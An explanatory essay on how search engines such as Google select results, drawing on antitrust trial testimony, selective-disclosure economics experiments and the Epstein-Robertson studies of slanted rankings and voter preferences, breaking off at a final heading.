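# Transparency in search and retrieval systems whose users cannot see how results are selected

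## How does a search engine pick ten results from billions of pages?

A search engine compares a short query with a stored collection of documents and returns a ranked list of those that seem to answer it. The company or body that runs the search engine is its operator. The searcher is an ordinary person who types the query and has no inside knowledge of how the system works, and a publisher is anyone whose pages or products could appear in the list. The searcher typically sees about ten results on a page, but not the pages the search engine left out or the rules it used to choose. Debates about transparency in search concern how much outsiders can learn about those hidden pages and rules, and whether learning it would help them notice a selection that favours one side or one seller without good reason.

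Much of what outsiders know about selection at Google comes from a courtroom. In October 2023 Pandu Nayak, a vice president of search at Google who leads its search quality team, testified in the antitrust case that the US Department of Justice and a group of states had brought against the company. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023) covers the morning, when Google's lawyer took Nayak through the stages of a search. The same court's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) covers the afternoon's cross-examination. Nayak was Google's witness, and Google's lead over Microsoft's Bing in user data was at issue, so the repeated assurance that clicks are only one factor among many deserves some caution. The stages themselves were common ground between the two sides. These are the counts that Nayak gave or accepted:

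| Stage | Documents remaining |
|---|---|
| Pages on the web | trillions |
| Pages in Google's index | hundreds of billions |
| Pages that match a simple query | up to 10 million |
| Pages retrieved for scoring | tens of thousands |
| Pages left after scoring | several hundred |
| Results shown | about ten |

The government's lawyer suggested that the index held about 400 billion documents in 2020. Nayak did not know the exact number and answered "maybe". If that figure is right, a page of ten results shows one in every 40 billion documents.

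### The index and the first cut

A search engine can select results only from its index, which is its stored collection of pages. Google fills its index by crawling, in which programs visit websites and download copies of their pages. Nayak doubted that anyone would want an index of the whole web, because so much of the web is spam. Google's index has also shrunk at times because web pages grew longer while storage stayed fixed, so in principle a page can be dropped for lack of disk space.

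Google's software may rewrite a query before looking anything up. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a set of notes that became a trial exhibit, describes Nayak entering "james allan umass" and opening an internal debugging tool. The tool showed "umass" turning into "University of Massachusetts" and "Allen" as another possible spelling of the surname. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, has said that a query of three or four words can grow to fifty terms in this way, according to Search Engine Land's *Google's Jeff Dean*.

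The software then consults an inverted index, which works like the index at the back of a book. Each word has a list, called a postings list, of the pages on which it occurs. Suppose that "medicine" occurs on pages 2, 8, 19, 40 and 77, and "pharmacy" on pages 3, 8, 12 and 40. Only pages 8 and 40 contain both words. Real lists are far too long to read to the end, so Google sorts them to put pages that are likely to be good early, and the software stops once it has collected tens of thousands of matches. In the past the sorting sometimes relied on PageRank, a score that Google computes from the links between pages. If the software stopped at page 12 in the example, it would never score page 40, even though that page contains both words.

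The pages that remain after this fast cut form the candidate set, which Dean put at about 30,000 pages. If ten million pages match a query, the cut discards 99.7 percent of them before any detailed comparison.

A page can also reach the candidate set through a system called RankEmbed, even if it does not contain the searcher's exact words. RankEmbed turns queries and documents into points in a mathematical space, placed so that a query lies close to the documents relevant to it, and retrieves the documents nearest to the query. Nayak agreed that RankEmbed adds "a few more" documents to those from the inverted index, "for some definition of few".

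### Signals, scores and clicks

Google next reduces the candidates to several hundred by scoring them. The scores are based on ranking signals, which are measured properties of a page, a query or a user that raise or lower a result. Nayak mentioned several hundred signals before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia and began with the most basic, the words on the page and where they occur. Links also count, as does their text, because it usually describes the linked page. Location matters in a search for pizza. Freshness matters for laptop reviews but hardly at all for a turkey recipe, so somebody has to decide when it should count.

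The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) groups the signals more simply. The three basic signals are links, page text and clicks, which together measure how well a document fits the query. A separate quality score measures trustworthiness. This score depends mostly on the site and changes little between queries, so a trusted site has an advantage on almost any query.

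The notes of the January call also indicate how the numbers combine. Each top-level signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw signals:

S = w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + …

Here each x is a raw measurement and each w is the weight Google gives it. If one x were the number of links to a page, going from 10 links to 100 would add as much to S as going from 100 to 1,000. Google then combines the top-level signals into a single score and sorts the pages by it.

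Click data, the record of which results earlier searchers chose, enters the ranking mainly through a system called Navboost. Navboost stores the clicks on past queries over 13 months (18 months before 2017) and separates them by place and type of device. An internal newsletter from 2014 illustrates the reason with the query "Norton Pub". People searching on a desktop computer meant the publishing company, while people on phones wanted a pub. The phone clicks were for a pub in Rochester, New York, which was of little use to people elsewhere. Clicks are limited as evidence because a page can collect them only after Google has shown it to someone. Poor pages can also attract clicks with tempting headlines. Nayak said that small improvements in page quality tend to make the click figures look slightly worse.

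### Reranking and the results page

A reranker is a slower and more accurate model that reorders a small set of candidates. Google's rerankers use deep learning, in which a large network of simple computing units learns patterns from examples instead of following engineers' rules. Under cross-examination in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Nayak agreed that one of them, RankBrain, adjusts the scores of only the top 20 or 30 documents because running it on hundreds would cost too much.

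Nayak gave that figure for RankBrain alone, but people sometimes apply it more broadly. Search Engine Land's *Google may be about to widen the SEO playing field*, a 2026 column by a consultant in search engine optimisation (the trade of helping pages rank higher), says that only the top 20 to 30 results reach Google's deep learning layer, although RankEmbed uses deep learning much earlier, during retrieval. The column is more convincing when it attributes the limit to computing demands that could change. It points to a new compression technique from Google's researchers that might allow deep learning to rank more results, though Google has not confirmed using it in Search.

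Another reranker, DeepRank, takes account of the order and context of words. Before DeepRank, Google's top result for the pharmacy query explained how to fill a prescription. With DeepRank, Google showed a page from the US health department on whether a friend or relative may collect a patient's medicine, which is what the searcher wanted to know.

The search engine also chooses how to arrange the results page. Organic results, which nobody paid to have shown, appear alongside advertisements and features such as maps and fact panels, which Google scores separately. The arrangement can also depend on the device. For the query "Bank of America", Google might put a map of cash machines first on a phone and the bank's home page first on a desktop. Two people may therefore see different pages for the same query without anything improper having happened.

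Statements since 2023 are consistent with this outline. Dean also describes applying methods that need progressively more computation to progressively fewer documents until about ten remain. The January 2025 notes mention "over 100" raw signals, while Nayak had spoken of several hundred, but these figures may not conflict because nobody defined how to count signals. According to the same notes, Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up around large language models. It seems safest to treat the sequence as well established and the individual counts as rough figures from 2023 or earlier.

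### When a language model writes the answer

In generative search, a language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more) writes an answer from documents that a retrieval system has fetched, usually with citations. The stages described above still come first. According to Google's documentation, quoted in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026), Google's systems check the ranked results for relevance and pass snippets of them to the model that writes its summaries, called AI Overviews. The model may run several related searches, writes its response from what they return, and links to pages that support it. AI Mode, Google's conversational search page, splits one question into many such searches (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Mode*). Google does not always use its full ranking to generate answers. According to the January 2025 notes,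 its Gemini app can draw on a system called FastSearch. The court's remedies opinion of September 2025, quoted by Search Engine Journal, describes FastSearch as a quick source of "limited organic search results" that derives mainly from RankEmbed. A chatbot's answer may thus rest on different pages from those a searcher would find by typing the same words into Google. Google also selects the links beside an AI Overview, weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

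### Why the process is hard to see

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank, including search engines. The first arises because companies and states deliberately keep some systems secret. The second arises because most people lack the technical skill to understand them. The third comes from how machine learning algorithms work and the scale at which they run.

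All three apply to Google. Nayak agreed that its search system is mostly proprietary, and that outsiders might know the general principles but probably not the details. The notes of the call with Kim give a commercial motive for this secrecy, which is that rivals who obtained Google's click logs could easily copy ranking methods that took its engineers years to develop. Yet even full publication would not help most searchers understand their results, since few could use a table of weights and logarithms.

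For years Google mostly avoided machine learning in ranking, because its engineers wanted to know exactly what had gone wrong when a result was bad. It began using machine learning more in 2015, with RankBrain. An internal presentation from 2019 gave "still a black box" as a reason for not handing the whole ranking over to deep learning, and when the government's lawyer asked what DeepRank had learned about language and the world, Nayak could not say precisely. Most of the signals are less opaque, however. According to Kim, engineers built almost every signal other than RankBrain and DeepRank by hand, so that they could find and repair faults.

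Google's secrecy probably does more than machine learning to keep searchers from knowing how their results were chosen. The debugging tool that Nayak demonstrated lists the ten results with their scores on each top-level signal and lets an engineer compare any two of them. Google can therefore explain, at least partly, why one page ranked above another, but searchers have no access to the tool. Even with it, they could not realistically check everything the engine had passed over, because spending one minute on each of ten million matching pages would take 19 years.

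### Selection, slant and manipulation

A search engine that shows ten results from millions of matching pages has to leave out nearly all of them, and any order it chooses will benefit some publishers more than others. If it didn't select, searchers would get an unsorted list full of spam. A page's absence from the results is therefore not by itself evidence of wrongdoing.

Scholars have worried about how search engines choose results for as long as Google has been prominent. Introna and Nissenbaum (2000), in *Shaping the Web*, argued that search engines systematically exclude some sites in favour of others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They considered this a political as well as a technical problem because it would narrow what the web could do for society. *The Politics of Search* (2010), a retrospective, credits them with introducing scholars to the subject. The Wilson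 Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality*, a summary of their article, cites an estimate that the web then had 800 million pages, most of which even the leading engines failed to index. An index of 400 billion documents is 500 times as large as the whole web was then. Getting into the index still matters, but a search engine can now discard an indexed page that matches every word of a query before scoring it.

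A slanted selection is a set or order of results that favours one side or seller more than relevance and quality warrant, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, one early Google signal compared how often searchers clicked a link with how often Google showed it. People tend to click whatever comes first, so the signal favoured pages already at the top until an engineer corrected for position. Manipulation means deliberately producing a slanted selection that passes for an ordinary one.

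A search engine's operator controls the index, the signals and their weights, and could manipulate results by tilting any of them towards its own products or opinions. Publishers can also manipulate results, by making pages that score better than they deserve. Content farms did this on a large scale. According to Kim, they paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. Nayak says advertisers built large sites of useless content to attract visitors from search and show them ads, at a time when Google judged quality partly by counting links. Google had to develop new quality signals in response.

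An operator's interventions can also be benign. After reports that Google's top link for "did the Holocaust occur" led to a Holocaust denier, the company changed its ranking to put reliable pages first. Few people would call that manipulation, since the new order better reflected the quality of the pages. But a searcher could not have distinguished it from a self-serving change by looking at the results page, because either one produces ten plausible links.

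## Why does a larger pool make a slanted selection harder to recognise?

An operator could mislead searchers by showing them only accurate pages. Ten million matching pages will usually include ten accurate, well-written ones that favour a given product or opinion. A searcher who sees only those ten cannot tell how many pages the operator had to search to find them. Economists study this problem as selective disclosure, in which one party chooses which pieces of true evidence to show another.

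### The disclosure game

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, described a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. If the buyer can detect that data are missing, withholding them does not help the salesman. The buyer assumes the missing data are as bad as they could be, so a salesman whose data are any better gains by revealing them. Eventually everything relevant is revealed, through a process economists call unravelling.

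Milgrom then supposed that the buyer can take in only k of the N pieces, so the salesman has an innocent reason to leave most of them out. There is an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own) where the salesman always reports the k most favourable pieces. The buyer knows this and assumes that each missing piece is no more favourable than the least favourable one reported.

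Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, turned Milgrom's idea into a laboratory game. A receiver guesses the state, a fact that is either good or bad. A sender knows the state and holds N signals, which are pieces of evidence that tend to look better when the state is good. Before the receiver guesses, the sender can show up to K signals but cannot forge any. The receiver wants to be right, while the sender always wants the receiver to believe that the state is good. Farina and colleagues call a sender who always shows the K best signals maximally selective. They measure informativeness by the correlation between the state and the receiver's guess, which is 1 if the guesses track the state perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it.

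With K fixed, informativeness falls to zero as N grows without limit, if there are finitely many grades of evidence and each can occur in either state. Even if top-grade evidence is rare in the bad state, a sender with enough signals will almost certainly hold K pieces of it. Senders in both states then show the same thing, so the receiver learns nothing.

### Three good balls from an urn

In the experiment the state was the colour of an urn, red (good) or yellow (bad) with equal probability. Each urn contained balls marked A, B, C or D in these proportions:

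| Urn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (good) | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow (bad) | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

A single random A is 4.5 times as likely to come from the red urn as from the yellow one. Now suppose that a sender draws N balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and shows the three best. The receiver sees three A's whenever the sender has drawn at least three. If p is the share of A's in the urn, the probability of this is one minus the probabilities of drawing no A, exactly one and exactly two:

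P(at least three A's) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ − Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ − ½N(N − 1)p²(1 − p)ᴺ⁻²

With ten balls from the yellow urn, the three subtracted terms are 34.9, 38.7 and 19.4 percent, which leaves 7.0 percent. For the red urn, they are 0.3, 2.1 and 7.6 percent, which leaves 90.0 percent. The two colours were equally likely to begin with, so the probability that the urn is red, given three A's, is 90.0 / (90.0 + 7.0), or about 93 percent.

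With 50 balls, the chances of getting zero, one or two A's from the yellow urn shrink to 0.5, 2.9 and 7.8 percent. A sender with a yellow urn can therefore show three A's 88.8 percent of the time, and a sender with a red urn almost always can.

| Balls drawn (N) | Three A's possible, red urn | Three A's possible, yellow urn | Probability of red, given three A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.1% | 0.1% | 99% |
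| 10 | 90.0% | 7.0% | 93% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 88.8% | 53% |

The receiver sees the same three letters in every row, but they are nearly conclusive evidence when the sender had three balls to choose from and hardly any evidence when the sender had 50. With 100 balls, the probability of red would be only 50.05 percent.

A larger pool can also help the receiver, up to a point. With only three balls, a sender with a red urn can show three A's just 9 percent of the time and must usually show something ambiguous. With ten balls, the same sender nearly always has three A's, while a sender with a yellow urn usually has to include something worse. The predicted correlation therefore rises from 0.69 to 0.84 as the number of balls (N) goes from 3 to 10, before falling to 0.22 at N = 50. Farina and colleagues attribute the rise to a revelation effect, in which weak evidence counts more heavily against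 a sender who had many balls to choose from. The fall comes from an imitation effect, in which senders in the bad state can more easily copy those in the good state.

### What the students did

414 undergraduates at Columbia University and New York University each played 30 rounds as either sender or receiver, with a new partner every round. K was 1 or 3, and N was K, 10 or 50, which gave six treatments. Receivers stated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when this guess was higher, and receivers were more likely to win points when it was more accurate. The analysis covers the last 15 rounds, by which time the players had some practice.

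Most senders (56 percent) followed the maximally selective strategy exactly, showing their best balls, in at least 80 percent of these rounds. When K was 3 and N was 50, about 17 percent of senders showed their best balls if the urn was red but often showed poor ones if it was yellow. They earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for the selective majority. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception-averse, because senders in this game could mislead but could not lie.

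The next table gives the correlation between the urn's colour and the guess. The "ideal receiver" is a hypothetical participant who knows how senders in that treatment behaved on average and draws the correct inference from each message.

| | N = K | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 3, actual receivers | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| K = 3, ideal receiver | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| K = 3, theory | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
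| K = 1, actual receivers | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The fall from 0.59 to 0.15 is large and statistically significant. Neither the small rise from 0.59 to 0.62 nor the decline when K was 1 is significant. At N = 50, the deception-averse senders left more information in the messages than the theory predicted, but receivers did not extract most of it.

Receivers understood that a bigger pool called for more doubt. When the sender showed a single A, their average guess was 0.82 if it was the sender's only ball and 0.64 if the sender had 50. The correct answer for an unselected ball is 0.82 (45/55). If every sender with an A showed it, the correct answer with 50 balls would be about 0.50. Some senders were more scrupulous, but even allowing for their actual behaviour, guesses with 50 balls were on average 10 points out of 100 too high when K was 1 and 12 when K was 3. Receivers who saw all three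 of a sender's three balls did not guess too high, so the error seems to come from how receivers allowed for missing balls, not from how they read the visible ones.

These students had advantages that searchers lack. They knew N and K, and after each round they saw the urn's colour and every ball the sender could have shown.

### Forgetting what is not on the screen

Psychologists and economists use the term "selection neglect" for the failure to correct for missing evidence. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied it at the University of Bonn, using a computer instead of a person to select the evidence. Participants estimated the average of six numbers drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them more numbers, following a rule they knew in advance. If they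 guessed above 100, it showed every remaining number above 100, adding lower ones only if needed to reach three.

In one task, participants who guessed high saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best estimate for each was 70 and the best estimate of the overall average was 110. The visible numbers alone averaged 130. The median answer was 120. In a control group that also saw a 70 for each missing number, the median was 110.

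About 60 percent of participants either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them altogether. Telling people the true answers after each round did not reduce the neglect. Making the arithmetic harder increased it, even where the missing numbers were just as easy to work out. A short on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they could not see cut it by about half. Enke concludes that many people never think of the missing numbers. If so, a searcher who is busy comparing ten laptops is unlikely to think about the ones the system left out.

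Selection neglect also appears when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' results, and it was worse when those others were more sophisticated.

### Which remedies reach the problem

Governments often require people to disclose hidden information, as when restaurants must display hygiene grades. The equivalent in the urn game is a rule that the sender must show exactly K balls. This would do little when N is large, because senders already fill nearly all their slots. With 50 balls, they filled 97 percent of their slots when K was 3 and all of them when K was 1. Their influence came from choosing which balls to show. A search engine also fills its results page almost always, so requiring it to show ten results would change little.

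Requiring senders to show their evidence would have helped little, even where they did conceal it. Farina and colleagues simulated this rule for the treatment in which the sender has one ball and may show it or not. The correlation stayed at 0.32, or rose to 0.34 if receivers were assumed to understand compulsory evidence better. The rule also prevents senders from helping receivers by withholding an A drawn from a yellow urn.

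Raising K, the number of balls shown, is more promising. Suppose that a sender with 50 balls had to show ten. The yellow urn yields ten or more A's only about 2.5 percent of the time, so ten A's would make red about 98 percent likely, compared with 53 percent for three A's. In theory, a larger K can never hurt a rational receiver, who sees everything the smaller selection would have contained and more. In the experiment, raising K from 1 to 3 lifted the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62 when N was 10. When N was 50, the correlation went from 0.23 to 0.15, which was not a significant difference. Farina and colleagues write that a higher K always benefits the receiver, but their results support this only where K is reasonably large compared with N. Because people have limited attention, Farina and colleagues also consider compressed formats such as nutrition labels, which lose some detail and need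 checking too.

A regulator could instead reduce N by naming the items that a sender must report. *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) showed that limiting a sender's choice makes disclosures more informative in some circumstances. Reducing N can also backfire, since a cut from ten balls to three would remove the revelation effect.

Banning selection outright is difficult because selection is hard to prove. An empty slot is visible, but three A's look the same whether the sender chose them or drew them blindly. Three random balls from a red urn will all be A's 9 percent of the time, which is too often for one such display to prove anything. But blind drawing would produce three A's from each of three different urns in a row less than one time in a thousand, even if all three urns were red. Proving selection therefore requires inspecting the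 sender's procedure or observing its results repeatedly, and outside auditors of search engines do both. Their task is harder than in the urn example because search engines are supposed to select. Auditors have to show that the results differ from a fair ranking, not just from a random one.

### When selected evidence is better than random evidence

Selection from a large pool can make a sample more informative, although the urn game might suggest that it always destroys information. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) proved this in *Strategic sample selection*. They compared a random sample with an equally large one made up of the best observations from a bigger pool, and found that which sample is more informative depends on how the errors in the data are distributed.

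Suppose a student's mark on an exam question equals the student's ability plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If the student may answer whichever of ten questions would give the highest mark, the expected mark rises by about 1.54, but the standard deviation of the error falls to about 0.59. An examiner who knows about the ten questions can subtract the 1.54 and get a more precise measure of ability than one random question would give. The working-paper version, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Strategic Sample Selection* (2017), also covers other error distributions. Selection hurts the examiner if the errors follow an exponential distribution, in which very large values are more common, and makes no difference if they follow a Gumbel distribution. As the pool grows without limit, the examiner's knowledge becomes perfect with normal errors but vanishes in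 the urn game.

The two results differ because nothing in the urn is better than an A. Once senders in both states can fill their slots with A's, a sender in the good state has no way to stand out. On an open-ended scale, better students' best marks are still higher. Search is probably closer to the urn, because a searcher can tell a competent page from a poor one but can hardly tell the best page out of ten million from the thousandth best.

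The examiner also has to know the size of the pool and correct for it properly. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, an experiment on a related model, researchers always gained from being able to manipulate their samples. Evaluators gained if they were neutral or inclined to approve, but lost if they were inclined to refuse.

### How well the model fits search

The sender in the urn game always wants the same answer, but operators often have no such preference. When someone asks whether a friend may collect a prescription, both the user and the operator want the most useful page to be shown, so a larger pool is simply an advantage. The model matters when their interests diverge, for instance when the operator sells one of the products in the results. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab et al., 2022) analyses a sender who cares about the truth but also has a personal leaning, and who can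 pass on just one of many true anecdotes. Even if the leaning is small, the sender will essentially choose the most extreme anecdote, although another would almost certainly have conveyed the truth nearly perfectly.

A slanted selection does not have to look extreme. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) considers senders who have a large body of data to show and can drop whatever they like from it. Their best strategy is to show data that looks like what they would naturally have if the truth were more favourable. On a results page, this might mean keeping a few critical reviews of the favoured product. This harms honest senders with good data, because receivers distrust them too.

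A page that gives equal room to both sides can still be slanted. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) model two opposed advocates and a receiver who averages whatever appears. Suppose that one study in five finds an effect of 9 and the rest find 4, so the true average is 5. If one advocate shows only 9s, the other shows only 4s, and each gets half the space, the receiver concludes that the average is 6.5. Their solution, within the model, is to give each study its own slot, which stays empty if the study's owner withholds it. The receiver can then see that 9s are rare and arrives at 5. In search results, by contrast, another page moves up to fill any gap.

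Searchers also do not know the size of the pool, N, which might be the ten million pages that match a query or the 30,000 or so that reach Google's candidate set. Milgrom suggested treating N as random and unverifiable but did not pursue it. Farina and colleagues did so for a simple case with one slot and two grades of evidence, and their main predictions still held. A careful receiver can partly make up for not knowing N. Suppose that a receiver thinks N is equally likely to be 3 or 50. Three A's are much easier to produce from 50 balls, so seeing them suggests a large pool, and the receiver puts the probability of red at only 55 percent. A receiver who assumes N is 3 puts it at 99 percent.

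Unlike the students, searchers can raise K by reading further down the list, but with a large pool they would have to read a lot. If an operator ranked 30,000 candidates by how well they suited its own case, and only 10 percent did, the favourable pages would not run out until about the 3,000th result. Rewording the query is quicker, but the same ranking system still chooses what appears. A different search engine offers a more independent check, as long as its operator does not share the first one's interests.

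## Do people notice when results have been slanted or paid for?

The students in the urn experiment knew that a sender had picked the balls they saw, and many still relied on them too heavily as evidence. Search engine users get no such notice. Experiments on search therefore have to test separately whether a slanted selection changes what people choose or believe and whether people notice the slant. People may follow a slant whether or not they notice it.

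### Rankings that favour one candidate

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson ran the best-known experiments on both questions and described them in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015). Epstein reprinted the whole paper in *America's Digital Shield* (2023) as part of testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The five experiments involved 4,556 people. The first three each had 102 participants from the San Diego area, the fourth had 2,100 Americans recruited online, and the fifth had 2,150 voters in India during the 2014 national election.

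In the first four experiments, participants read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election, and said which one they would vote for. They knew almost nothing about either candidate. They then spent up to 15 minutes on Kadoodle, a mock search engine with 30 real search results over five pages, and chose again. Independent raters had judged how strongly each linked web page favoured either candidate. All participants could open the same 30 pages, but the order depended on their group. One group saw the most pro-Gillard pages first and the most pro-Abbott pages last, a second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

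In the first experiment, all six results on the first page favoured the same candidate. To disguise the slant in the second, Epstein and Robertson swapped the results in positions 4 and 27, so that one result on the first page favoured the opponent. In the third and fourth, they swapped positions 3 and 28 instead, which put the opposing result one place higher. The table shows the outcomes for people who saw a slanted ranking.

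| Experiment | People shown a slanted ranking | Reported shift | Net gain for the favoured candidate, as a share of those people | Showed awareness of the slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 48.4% | 22.1% | 25% |
| San Diego, opposing page at rank 4 | 68 | 63.3% | 27.9% | 15% |
| San Diego, opposing page at rank 3 | 68 | 36.7% | 16.2% | 0% |
| US online, opposing page at rank 3 | 1,400 | 37.1% | 18.6% | 8.6% |
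| India, 2014 election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6% | 0.5% |

The San Diego experiments were small. In the third, where nobody noticed the slant, the three groups' final votes did not differ significantly. The online experiment disguised the slant in the same way, used a far larger sample, and found a clear difference, so it provides most of the evidence.

Epstein also told the senators that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. The experiments can't support that claim, because they measured what happens when researchers slant a ranking, not whether Google ever slanted one.

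### What the reported shift measures

Readers easily mistake the "reported shift" for the share of voters who changed their minds. Epstein and Robertson call it vote manipulation power and define it as

M = (x′ − x) / x

where x is the number of people in the slanted groups who backed the favoured candidate before searching, and x′ is the number who did so afterwards. In the online experiment, support for Gillard in the pro-Gillard group rose from 317 to 489, and support for Abbott in the pro-Abbott group rose from 384 to 472. So x is 701, x′ is 961, and M is 260/701, or 37.1 percent. But the two groups contained 1,400 people, and 260 is only 18.6 percent of them. M is about twice as large because only about half of the participants backed the favoured candidate at the start.

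After searching, 54 percent of the control group preferred Gillard, compared with 70 percent of the people who saw the pro-Gillard ranking and 33 percent of those who saw the pro-Abbott one. Slanting the ranking therefore raised her support by about 16 points or lowered it by about 21. These effects are large, but the participants had almost no prior opinion.

In *Watching the watchers*, a critique published by AlgorithmWatch, Zweig recalculated the results for India, where participants knew the three candidates well. The favoured candidate gained between 2 and 4 percent of all participants, depending on who it was. Zweig also showed that M can exceed 100 percent, which is unremarkable for a growth rate but impossible for a share of voters. For example, if each of three candidates goes from 200 to 420 supporters in the group of 600 that sees results favouring them, M is 110 percent.

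The paper's summary nevertheless states that slanted rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences "by 20% or more". According to Zweig, this figure comes from India, where M was 10.6 percent for the full sample. It rose to 19.8 percent after Epstein and Robertson removed 56 people who had moved against the slant. They reasoned that an operator could avoid showing such people a slanted ranking. But the operator would have to identify them beforehand, and removing people because they moved against the slant is bound to make the remaining effect look bigger. An even more widely quoted figure, 80 percent, comes from moderate Republicans in the US online experiment. They were one of many overlapping groups that Epstein and Robertson examined, and searching through enough small groups will turn up an extreme value by chance.

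One of Zweig's objections goes too far. Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest lead that a slanted ranking could overturn as

W = i × u × M

where i is the share of voters who are online and u is the share of those who are undecided. They describe M here as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed, and Zweig is right that it isn't. The formula still works for two candidates if the undecided voters start out evenly split. Suppose that 80 of 100 voters are online and eight of those are undecided, with four leaning each way. An M of 25 percent turns four supporters into five, so one voter in eight has switched. The other candidate drops to three, which creates a lead of two votes in 100, and the formula also gives 2 percent. The harder question is whether M would be anywhere near 25 percent in a real campaign, and the result from India suggests that it would be lower.

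### Who noticed, and whether it helped

Epstein and Robertson asked participants whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" them. They avoided asking directly about bias because a leading question can prompt people to report a bias they never saw. They counted a participant as aware only if the participant answered yes and then wrote a comment that indicated awareness of bias. They concede that this probably missed some people. Anyone who saw the slant but didn't mind it, or didn't take the trouble to write about it, would have counted as unaware.

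In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) used the same mock search engine, without disguising the slant, and asked 1,137 Americans a similar question. The topics were artificial intelligence, fracking and whether people are born gay. The experimenters admitted only people who said they had no strong beliefs on the topic.

| Topic | Backed the favoured view before and after | Reported shift | Net gain as a share of people shown a slanted ranking | Noticed the slant |
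|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 124 → 155 | 25.0% | 12.6% | 38.2% |
| Fracking | 136 → 178 | 30.9% | 14.7% | 50.3% |
| Sexual orientation | 135 → 159 | 17.8% | 9.5% | 28.6% |

The effect therefore extends beyond obscure Australian politicians, although the same research group ran this replication with the same equipment. Epstein and Li also collected the data in March 2016, eight years before publishing them.

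Across the two sets of experiments, between a quarter and a half of participants noticed an undisguised slant. When one of the six pages, at rank 3, took the opposing view, under 10 percent noticed. The comparison is loose because the topics and samples differed, but it fits the theory that a slanted selection works best when it includes a little contrary evidence. The opposing page apparently made the rest look like an ordinary set of results.

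Noticing the slant did not appear to protect people from it. In the US online experiment, M was 45.0 percent among the 120 people who showed awareness and 36.3 percent among the 1,280 who did not. Epstein and Robertson suggest that awareness strengthens the effect, perhaps because people trust search engines so much that they take a lopsided ranking as a judgment of the candidates. Their evidence is thin, because the margins of error overlap and only ten people in India noticed any slant. Reading more of the slanted pages may also have made some people both more likely to notice the slant and more persuaded by it.

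### Order or exposure?

A slanted ranking could influence people in two ways. They might give more weight to a page because it ranks higher, which psychologists call an order effect. Or they might read more pages from the favoured side, which is an exposure effect. In the experiments by Epstein and his colleagues, the two overlapped because people read the pages that ranked highest.

Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tried to separate them. They analysed responses from 364 people with mild opinions on one of five questions, such as whether zoos should exist. Everyone saw ten results, five on each side, and spent at least two minutes exploring them. Only the order varied. The least slanted order mixed the two sides, while the most slanted put all five results from one side first.

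Seventy percent of participants changed their attitude by at least one point on a seven-point scale. The average size of the change did not differ significantly between the three levels of slant, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no difference by about 8.6 to 1. Participants also judged the lists equally diverse whatever the order. Every list did contain five results from each side, but participants could not tell from their overall impression of a list when one side had all the best positions.

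The main test ignored the direction of change, which is a weakness. If people typically move about one point up or down after reading on a topic, a slanted order could turn many of the downward moves into upward ones without changing their average size. When Draws and colleagues looked at direction, they found signs of this in the most slanted version. People who saw the supporting pages first became 0.50 points more favourable on average, while those who saw the opposing pages first became 0.17 points less favourable. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is suggestive at best.

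People's clicks suggest that rank matters mainly because it determines what they read. In the most slanted version, supporting pages made up 74 percent of clicks when they came first and 32 percent when they came last. Across the whole study, people who opened a higher proportion of supporting pages tended to become more favourable (a correlation of 0.34). Which side ranked higher made no detectable difference among the 77 people who read equal numbers of pages from both sides. However, these people chose for themselves what to open, and a small effect could easily go undetected in a group of 77.

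Epstein prefers the explanation that people learn to trust whatever ranks highest, because most searches are for simple facts and the right answer is usually at the top. In one experiment, he and Robertson first gave participants simple factual searches in which the answers appeared at random positions. A politically slanted ranking then had less influence on them. The participants may have trusted the top results less, but they may also have learned to read further down, in which case exposure would explain the result equally well.

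If rankings influence people mainly by determining what they see, then moving a page down the list has much the same effect as leaving it out for anyone who doesn't scroll, and a balanced first page protects only those who read most of it. Epstein and Robertson cite an analysis of about 300 million clicks in which half went to the first two results and 91.5 percent went to the first page.

### How closely do mock pages resemble real search?

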